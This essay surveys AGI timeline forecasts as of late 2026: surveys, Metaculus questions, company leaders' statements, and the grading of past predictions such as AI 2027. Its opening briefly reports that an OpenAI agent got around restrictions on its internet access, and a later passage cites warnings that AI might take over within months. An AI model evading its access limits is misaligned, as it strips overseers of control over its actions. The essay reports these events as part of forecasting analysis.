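Companies have already broken the stricter condition. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what Zvi, in *AI #188*, describes as alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably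 behave as its developers intended.

These pauses probably don't amount to a substantial slowdown. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by November. METR finished its study of Anthropic at the end of October, so the pace it measured already reflects some of the pauses. The forecasts also concern the first company to build a SAR, so a pause at one company matters little if a rival of similar strength keeps working.

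If every leading company paused for two months before reaching a SAR, the forecasters' medians would move from between May and November 2027 to between July 2027 and January 2028, and at least one forecaster would no longer expect a SAR in 2027. A six-month pause would move the range to between November 2027 and May 2028. These figures assume that progress resumes where it stopped. The delay could be shorter if researchers kept developing ideas during the pause, or longer if new safety requirements slowed the work afterwards.

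The chance of such a slowdown is hard to judge but no longer negligible. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written a second essay on pacing AI development, with proposals for legislation. It also reports that OpenAI has suggested a measure for tracking progress so that companies could pace it. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a SAR safe.

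An unconditional forecast has to include that possibility. Suppose a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a substantial slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of such a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A forecaster with these estimates would think that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no slowdown, but that it probably won't arrive that year once the chance of a slowdown is included.

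## Surveys, forecasting platforms and the stated views of individuals

Most people who forecast AGI answer a survey, enter a date on a forecasting platform or name a year in an interview, without publishing a model. Their answers range from "already here" to the second half of the century. By September 2026, executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had claimed that AGI existed, a claim Shane Legg called premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. A few months earlier, a panel of experts had given a median forecast of 2050.

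80,000 Hours compares five kinds of forecaster and finds that each has its own weaknesses, so their forecasts neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive before 2030.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Institute has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025. Its experts are AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, and most of its superforecasters qualified through their accuracy on geopolitical questions. According to the Institute's working paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

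The eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* gives the sample as 205 experts, 52 superforecasters and 601 members of the public. The superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047. The experts' median was 2050, and they gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The experts' chances fall to about 20% and 60% after allowing for the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Institute didn't ask for the chance by the end of 2027, but the experts' figure must be well below 20%.

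A median doesn't show how much the panelists differ. In the panel's earlier answers, about half the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Such surveys are easy to misread. In an earlier question, the Institute described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average expert expected 23% to choose the fastest. The Institute first reported such answers as probabilities, then corrected its report after readers objected. An expert could be certain that a quarter of the panel will choose the fastest scenario and still think it has no chance of winning a majority. The AGI question avoids this problem because respondents directly estimate the probability that a majority will agree.

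The panel also forecast when AI will succeed at 80% of the software tasks that take people eight hours or more, as METR measures it, which needs no definition of AGI. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best measured value was 1.5 hours, which is 2.4 doublings short of eight. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach eight hours in about September 2027, so the experts must have expected the trend to slow down.

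Three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours (Naam gives 4 hours for the same model). The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours.

The panelists have slowly raised their expectations. In the summer of 2025 and again in this survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's next survey, which ran until 10 June and was about risks. The 2050 median is therefore six months older than METR's study of Anthropic.

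### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. In 2022, 738 researchers gave a median of 2059. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a median of 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. In the next survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in 2026, the median was 2042.

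Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when either would arrive.

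Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and people with strong opinions about the future of AI may have been more likely to reply. Researchers who publish good work are also not necessarily good forecasters. The larger problem for a forecast about 2027 is that the latest survey dates from December 2024, when respondents knew about OpenAI's o1 but METR had not yet published its time-horizon trend and nobody had seen the models of 2026.

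### Metaculus and the slowest criterion

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus. Most of the "AGI" dates that people quote from it come from two questions, one about "weakly general AI" and the other about the "first general AI system". Each requires a single system to pass four tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* gives the criteria for the first question. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the second question on the rival platform Manifold, repeats that question's criteria.

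| | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot competition | a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine |
| Questions | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad academic test |
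| Mathematics or coding | the 75th percentile on the SAT's mathematics section, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | exploring every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assembling a complicated model car from its instructions |

In August 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of 2028 for weakly general AI, and about 1,900 gave a median date of 2033 for the first general AI system.

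A system that must pass four tests can't arrive until AI can pass the last of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks that by the end of 2029 AI will have a 95% chance of passing the academic test, 95% for programming, 80% for conversation and 40% for the model car. The forecast then depends mostly on robotics, because the chance of passing all four can't be higher than 40%, and is only 29% if the tests are independent.

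On another Metaculus question, about 180 forecasters expected an AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test in 2029, four years before the forecast for the first general AI system. The robotics requirement, assembling a model car, is probably the main reason for the gap, because language models already do well on academic questions and programming problems. But crowds also disagree about conversation alone, as more than 1,100 people on Manifold expected an AI to pass a similar Turing test in 2034.

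Metaculus' forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later, even though models were improving quickly. In February 2025 the date was October 2027. By the end of August 2025 it had moved earlier, to 19 April 2027, with an interquartile range of January 2026 to June 2030, according to a saved copy of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A year later it was 2028. The question's criteria probably explain the later date better than any loss of confidence in AI. Companies train their models on much of the internet, which contains far more SAT papers than the criteria's limit of ten, and they have little reason to train a special model just to settle the question.

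The forecast date for the first general AI system has hardly moved. It was July 2032 in February 2025, September 2032 in March 2026 (according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki), and 2033 in August 2026.

In February 2025 Metaculus also showed a median of 42 months from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI. Counting from October 2027, that gives April 2031, though medians from different questions don't strictly add up. This is more than a year before the date for the first general AI system, because only the general system has to assemble a model car.

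### Company leaders

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has named some of the earliest dates for AGI. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* lists him among the leaders who shortened their forecasts in early 2025, when he thought a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years. At Davos in January 2026 he still expected AGI within a few years, possibly in 2027. He argued that AI would soon handle most software engineering from start to finish and then speed up its own development, though chip supply and training time could slow this down.

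Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that by the end of the year the company would have an internal system he would call AGI. He was using the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which doesn't require a system to be released. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way to AGI. The figure is hard to interpret without a scale, and the last 20% could take longer than the rest.

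Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast several times in two years. In early 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. In December 2025 he said five to ten years. He repeated that at Davos in January, but also gave roughly even odds of AGI by 2030 there. By early summer he was saying "2030 plus or minus a year". In October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026). That is close to his early 2025 forecast.

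Hassabis also has an unusually demanding definition of AGI. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him at Davos defining it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the originality of an Einstein or a Picasso. He added physical skill to the list and said that today's systems were "nowhere near" this standard.

Legg's forecast has been much steadier. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reports that in March 2024 he stood by his earlier prediction of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, and in November he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 above 50%.

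By keeping his estimate at 50%, he became more optimistic, because less time was left. Suppose that in March 2024 he meant by the end of 2028, and thought that AGI had the same chance of arriving each month if it hadn't arrived already. Without new evidence, his estimate should have fallen to about 28% by September 2026.

### Researchers and commentators in November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic prompted some alarming statements, but few of them were forecasts of AGI. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself. He saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people, or that someone or something would overthrow the government. According to Zvi, he also thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. These warnings imply much more capable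 AI in 2027, but Christiano was describing what that AI might do. His phrase "a reasonable chance" is also imprecise, since it could mean 5% or 40%.

Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She was describing where a simple extrapolation leads, and she could accept that while expecting something to slow progress. Dilmegani's roundup still lists her older estimate of a 50% chance of human-like AI by 2040, and readers could easily mistake it for her current view.

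Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at a little below 50%. He worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year, when it is only a possibility.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), part of an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, lists nine predictions. The ninth, in full, is "AGI 2027." Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that nobody can grade this prediction, because it comes with no definition of AGI. A more useful prediction on the list is that an autonomous AI team will set its own agenda and beat human-led model research, given equal time and computing power. Such a team would be close to a SAR, and someone could run the experiment.

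### Sceptics

Gary Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI but rejects his date. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he ruled out AGI in 2026 and 2027, arguing that language models were still unreliable and that making them larger was bringing diminishing returns. By mid-2026 he had ruled it out for the rest of the decade.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AGI is about ten years away because current agents are not close to general ability, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). He took this view before most of the 2026 evidence appeared.

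Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, however large they become. Many academics agree at least in part. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't rule out an early date, since companies also change their approaches. Reasoning models, for example, were a new approach in 2024, built on top of language models.

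### The forecasts side by side

The table also includes Samotsvety, a small team with a strong forecasting record. Its eight participants updated their AGI forecast in January 2026, giving a 10% chance that AGI would arrive in 2026 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2164.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Condition | Central estimate | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
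| Altman | 2026 | AGI, OpenAI's Charter | may be internal only | end of 2026 | not given |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AGI or powerful AI | none stated | a few years, possibly 2027 | not given |
| State of AI Report | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | none stated | 2027 | not given |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI (able to automate all white-collar work) | no substantial deliberate slowdown | around 2027 or soon after | 35–65% |
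| Zvi | November 2026 | SAR | none stated | not given | a little under 50% |
| Legg | November 2026 | minimal AGI | none stated | before 2028 | over 50% |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognition | none stated | 2028 or 2029 | not given |
| Metaculus | August 2026 | weakly general AI | public announcement | 2028 | under 50% |
| Metaculus | August 2026 | first general AI system | public announcement | 2033 | under 50% |
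| Karpathy | by early 2026 | AGI | none stated | about ten years away | not given |
| Samotsvety | January 2026 | AGI | none stated | 2041 | at least 10% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | machines better and cheaper at every task | science continues undisrupted | 2042 | 10% in the 2023 survey |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | spring 2026 | AGI on sale at limited cost | panel agrees before 2100 | 2047 | not given |
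| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | spring 2026 | AGI on sale at limited cost | panel agrees before 2100 | 2050 | well under 20% |
| Marcus | mid-2026 | AGI, Hassabis's definition | none stated | after this decade | close to zero |

### How much of the gap comes from definitions

Legg and Hassabis work at the same company, but at the start of 2026 they seemed to disagree by years about when AGI would arrive. Legg expected minimal AGI around 2028, while Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, that is, between 2031 and 2036.

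Legg and Hassabis were forecasting different systems. Legg also uses "full AGI" for AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. This is close to what Hassabis means by AGI, apart from the physical skill. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so between 2031 and 2034. That range lies inside Hassabis's. Matching the definitions reduces the gap between the midpoints of their ranges from more than five years to one.

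If Hassabis still requires AGI to match Einstein and Picasso, his October forecast of 2028 or 2029 is now about four years earlier than Legg's date for full AGI. Either he has become much more optimistic than Legg or he was using an easier definition in October. CNA reports that Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which could mean a typical brain or the best that any brain has done.

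Forecasts can differ widely even after their definitions are matched. The AI Futures Project's forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are more than two decades apart, and definitions can explain perhaps five years of that gap. TED-AI is in most respects a higher standard of ability than the Institute's AGI, but the Institute's AGI must also be sold at a limited price, and a panel must agree that it exists. Even if these extra steps took five years, which is a generous allowance, the AI Futures Project's forecasters would give the Institute's AGI at least a 35% chance by the end of 2032, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. The Institute's median expert gives it about a 20% chance by 2039.

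### Dates, inside information and incentives

Some of the remaining gap exists because the forecasts were made at different times. In response to METR's report, Lifland moved his median for a SAR about three years earlier. If the Institute repeated its AGI question now, its panelists would probably give earlier dates too. But an update as large as Lifland's would still leave their median in the late 2040s, and the panel has so far moved much less than he has.

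People inside AI companies, and the few outsiders they let in, can see unreleased models and private data. This is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously, but the evidence they see is mixed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published its own research data in November, in more detail than Anthropic had allowed METR to publish. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Its staff still valued the help from AI, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI could honestly forecast different dates from the evidence they each see.

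The alarmed forecasts of November were also less independent than their number suggests, because most of the forecasters had read the same METR report and belong to a small community. Cotra, for example, works for METR and is married to Christiano.

Company leaders benefit when investors and customers expect AGI soon, and Benaich invests in AI companies. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. But financial incentives don't explain all of these views. Amodei has called for companies to slow the release of their most advanced models, which would delay his own products, and Christiano's warnings do little to promote OpenAI. Public sceptics have incentives too, because they have reputations to protect. These incentives are a reason to check each forecaster's record. Todd (2026) found in *Recent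 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress, while superforecasters had been much too cautious.

### What they really disagree about

Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the best sceptics no longer dispute where AI is heading. They accept that it will automate more of AI research and surpass people in more fields, but they expect this to happen more slowly and unevenly, with more gradual economic change. The panel's forecast of eight-hour tasks illustrates this disagreement about speed. The experts knew what METR had measured and expected the trend to slow, while the forecasters who favour 2027 expected it to continue or accelerate.

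A second disagreement is about problems that researchers have identified but not solved. In April 2026 Hassabis said that AI still couldn't learn continuously from experience, lost track of information over long tasks and made basic errors of logic. Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott of the website AI Frontiers describe similar problems. They believe continual learning needs at least one breakthrough, yet they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and an 80% chance by 2030, partly because the leading companies have made the problem a priority. Marcus also thinks essential abilities are missing, but he concludes that AGI won't arrive this decade.

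Trends in benchmark scores can't settle this, because they can't be used to predict a breakthrough that hasn't happened. The date of a SAR may depend less on the breakthrough than the date of AGI does. A company could give its research agents written notes and retrain them often, which might be enough for research even if the agents could never learn an unfamiliar job the way a new employee does.

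## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2027 or in 2050. But many of the same forecasters also predicted benchmark scores, company revenue, the length of tasks AI can complete and how much people would use it. Some of those predictions can now be checked, and most people's were too low. It is much less clear whether this supports an early date for AGI.

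### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd published his comparison in October 2026, starting with his own forecasts. In March 2025 he wrote an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, with rough numbers for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026. He now considers about three of those numbers on track and three or four too low. He also joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, which let him compare five of his formal forecasts with those of experts, superforecasters and the public.

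| Question | What most forecasters expected | What Todd expected | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | less than Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | well under 23% | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
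| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 12% by 2027 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Todd's forecasts for the mathematics and programming scores were far too low. The results for his other three forecasts are within the ranges he gave. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better.

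He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 32% in two years, but a forecaster who sees it rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points every six months will predict only 10%.

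The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027.

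Company leaders were the only group that mostly expected too much, though Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to 18. The upper end is three times as long as predicted, which is more than a slight error. If longer forecasts slipped by the same proportion, Dario Amodei's "two or three years" from early 2025 would become two to nine years, or 2027 to 2034. Todd doesn't apply his rule to longer forecasts, but it gives little support for 2027 in particular.

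### How the choice of questions affects the result

Todd scored several forecasts before their deadlines, which makes forecasters look too cautious. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low, but it couldn't be proved too high until the year ended. Todd admits that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may well be too high, but it doesn't count as a miss.

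His questions also overlap. Mathematics scores, programming scores and METR's time horizon all rise when companies get better at training models on problems with checkable answers. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would have missed on all three, so the misses are not independent evidence.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Some company leaders were wrong about this. The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions* quotes Altman as "delighted to be wrong" in having expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. The superforecasters would score better, and the company leaders worse, on a list with more questions about jobs and fewer about benchmarks.

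Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this claim as "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

Open Philanthropy found the same split in an earlier forecasting tournament on Metaculus, where people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that Kelsey Piper helped to write, language models also surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023.

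Even a numerical forecast can be hard to score. The Institute's panel expected AI to reach 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, and AI reached 33% on an earlier set of problems. Todd's figure of 53% presumably comes from a different set. The panel's forecast was too low by either figure, but the size of the error depends on which set of problems is used.

### Forecasts made for 2025

People who follow AI closely had already made better forecasts than the panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were nearly exact on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering problems. Their forecast was too high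 for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where they expected 88% and the best model reached 81%. It was too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and the best model reached 82%.

The forecasters were less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about test results. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

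The State of AI Report grades its own predictions every year. According to Lee, it marked two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. A Chinese laboratory topped a major leaderboard, as predicted. The prediction that AI would make a scientific discovery on its own was marked only partly right, because experts disagree about how much of the reported work the AI did without help.

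These marks are stricter than they look, because a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. The report predicted that AI agents would handle more than 5% of large retailers' online sales and that advertising aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. People did start shopping through agents, but the prediction was wrong because both figures were too high. Without the figures, the forecasters could easily have claimed success. They could do the same with this year's "AGI 2027" prediction, because it leaves the term undefined.

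### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published that February. They asked how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario, so a grade of 50% means that it had covered half the expected distance. The overall grade was about 65%, although the measures behind it differed widely:

- **Coding test.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
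- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, four months later than a company reached that value in the scenario.
- **Task length.** METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in the authors' April 2025 model. Compared with the graph they had originally published, which contained an error, the figure was 66%.

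The overall grade also depends on how the authors average the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors averaged by category instead, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. This is sensible because they were least sure how capable a given amount of computing power would make AI.

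Later grades were higher. In July 2026 the authors added a note that the pace was "more like 75%", and Todd cites an August estimate of 70–90%. Stretching the scenario's timeline converts the grades into dates. In the scenario, AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

| Pace since April 2025 | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
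| 70% | October 2027 | March 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

In February the authors thought the dates in the first row were too early because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. Adjusting for this moved the dates to mid-2028 for automated coding and mid-2030 for superintelligence. So the predictions for 2025 could earn a fairly good grade even if nothing dramatic happened in 2027.

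The scenario also becomes harder to match over time, because progress in it keeps accelerating. In a central version of the authors' 2025 model, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was 3 to 4 hours in March. If that doubles every four months, it will be 15 to 19 hours by the end of the year. Even at METR's fastest estimate of the trend, it would be under 35 hours. The 80% time horizon was on schedule in February, but it will probably be well behind by December, if it can still be measured then.

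Revenue, by contrast, has exceeded the forecast. Todd notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

### Behind the scenario and five months ahead of it

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's study of Anthropic was right, AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. AI itself could still be behind the scenario, because most of the grades measure how far AI has come since April 2025, while the November claim is about how much AI is adding to the current speed of progress.

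凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune") reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's capability index until October 2025, and about 29 a year since. If the faster rate is real and continues, AI that is now behind the scenario could catch up.

AI's effect on research had received the lowest grade in February, 17%. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, saw this as a serious problem for the scenario because he considers that effect the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the grade was misleading. The authors had come to believe that AI was helping research less in April 2025 than they had thought, so the effect started lower but was rising about as fast as they had predicted.

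To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the scenario has AI speeding up research by 20% in April and by 40% at the end of the year, while the true figures are 5% and 24%. The true speed-up grew by 19 points, almost as much as predicted. But it ended only 4 points above the scenario's starting value, out of a predicted 20, so it gets a grade of 20%.

Being five months ahead after 19 months equals a grade of about 126%. A closely related measure was 17% nine months earlier. Some of that change must come from how people estimate AI's effect on research, since nobody can observe that effect directly.

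Whether the claim holds also depends on where the true figure falls in METR's range. In the scenario, algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 as they would without AI. METR's central estimate implies about 2.4 times, but the bottom of its range implies about 1.5, which would put AI behind the scenario. Naam found that AI is even further behind on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. Most capabilities have improved more slowly than in the scenario and revenue has grown faster, but the evidence is still too uncertain to grade the scenario's central claim.

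### A company's prediction and a sceptic's

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all code anyone produces, and in that sense he was wrong. In October, after the deadline, Michigan Public (2025) reported that AI had changed how some developers worked and that there were fewer of the most junior engineers, but that AI might not lead to a new age of automation.

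The phrase Michigan Public quotes, "90% of the code", does not specify whose code and could refer to Anthropic's own. Even then, he probably missed the deadline, since Anthropic put Claude's share at more than 80% in May 2026, eight months after it. That fits Todd's rule that six months can turn into 18.

Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is months away. Redwood Research gave this about a 6% chance, using a stricter, checkable definition of the term. It also regretted that Anthropic had made no intermediate predictions, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the forecast was on track.

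*My AI Predictions for 2027* (Lunt, 2025) lists sceptical predictions for the end of 2027 that are unusually easy to check. Lunt expects wide agreement by then that language models are reaching a plateau. Lunt also expects that these models will still be unable to produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and that AI will neither fully automate AI research nor outperform most coders.

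Two of these predictions already look doubtful. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have kept rising steadily, and the mathematical results of 2026, if they hold up, are hard to call accidents. Those results also count against Lunt's argument that language models handle recall and step-by-step logic well but can't make the unconscious connections behind original ideas. The most important prediction here, that AI won't fully automate AI research, has more than a year to run.

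### When a forecaster changes his mind

In November 2025, Kokotajlo said publicly that his own forecast was later than 2027. Marcus treated this as conclusive in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2027 or during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

A year later Kokotajlo returned his forecast to 2027. Neither this revision nor the one in 2025 could officially reinstate or postpone the scenario, because a revised forecast only shows what one person believes after seeing new evidence. It may be wrong in the same way as the forecast it replaces.

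Marcus had better arguments that didn't depend on what Kokotajlo believes. When the scenario came out, he had called its reasoning thin and thought the future was far more likely to depart from it than to follow it. His prediction about Trump's second term is also clear enough to score, but not before 2029.

### What a good record says about AGI

Epoch AI found that, in the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 did about as well at short-term forecasts as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These results therefore give no reason to put more weight on the long-term forecasts of people who expect AGI soon.

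People can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, but his forecast doesn't depend on benchmark scores rising slowly, because he thinks they are a poor guide to how close AGI is.

When two views predict almost the same results, those results are only weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and thinks this year's benchmark scores were 60% likely if AGI arrives by then and 50% likely if it doesn't. After seeing the scores, they should raise their estimate from 30% to only 34%.

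Newman argues in Second Thoughts that this will remain the case for some time. He thinks the forecast of an intelligence explosion and the more gradual alternatives predict much the same things until AI is already very advanced. Lifland expects useful evidence before then, but agrees that it will be easy to misread.

Even so, some forecasts that put AGI late have lost support. The Institute's experts expected the growth in time horizons to slow, but it had not slowed by May 2026. Experts whose dates for AGI relied on a slowdown now have a reason to move them earlier, though people who share Erdil's view do not.

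Evidence from outside the tests should separate the two views better, but it is mixed. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, wrote in November 2026 that people who predicted rapid improvement had clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption in growth, jobs and daily life more puzzling. The main exception is revenue, which has grown faster than even *AI 2027* predicted. Customers pay for what AI does for them, regardless of its test scores. Newman considers that revenue enormous for such a young technology, but tiny for one that could do what its test scores imply.

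A superhuman AI researcher could arrive without much effect on the wider economy, so the best evidence of one will come from research itself. The scenario's authors planned to track AI's effect on research, along with revenue and time horizons, through 2026. They warned in February that these measures would probably not be enough to show by the end of the year whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

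## The argument that superintelligence comes before AGI

Some writers expect AI to become far better than people at the work that matters most while it still fails at things ordinary people can do. This is close to the reverse of the usual forecast, in which AGI arrives before superintelligence. If these writers are right, the date AI meets a definition of AGI is a poor guide to when it will have its largest effects.

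### Premises and conclusion

The argument has no single author, and the writers who use it stress different parts of it. Its steps are roughly these:

1. AI's abilities are uneven, so one system can be superhuman at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others.
2. AI becomes AGI only when its weakest abilities reach human level.
3. The power and impact of AI depend mainly on its strongest abilities.
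4. AI can therefore have a superhuman impact before it becomes AGI.

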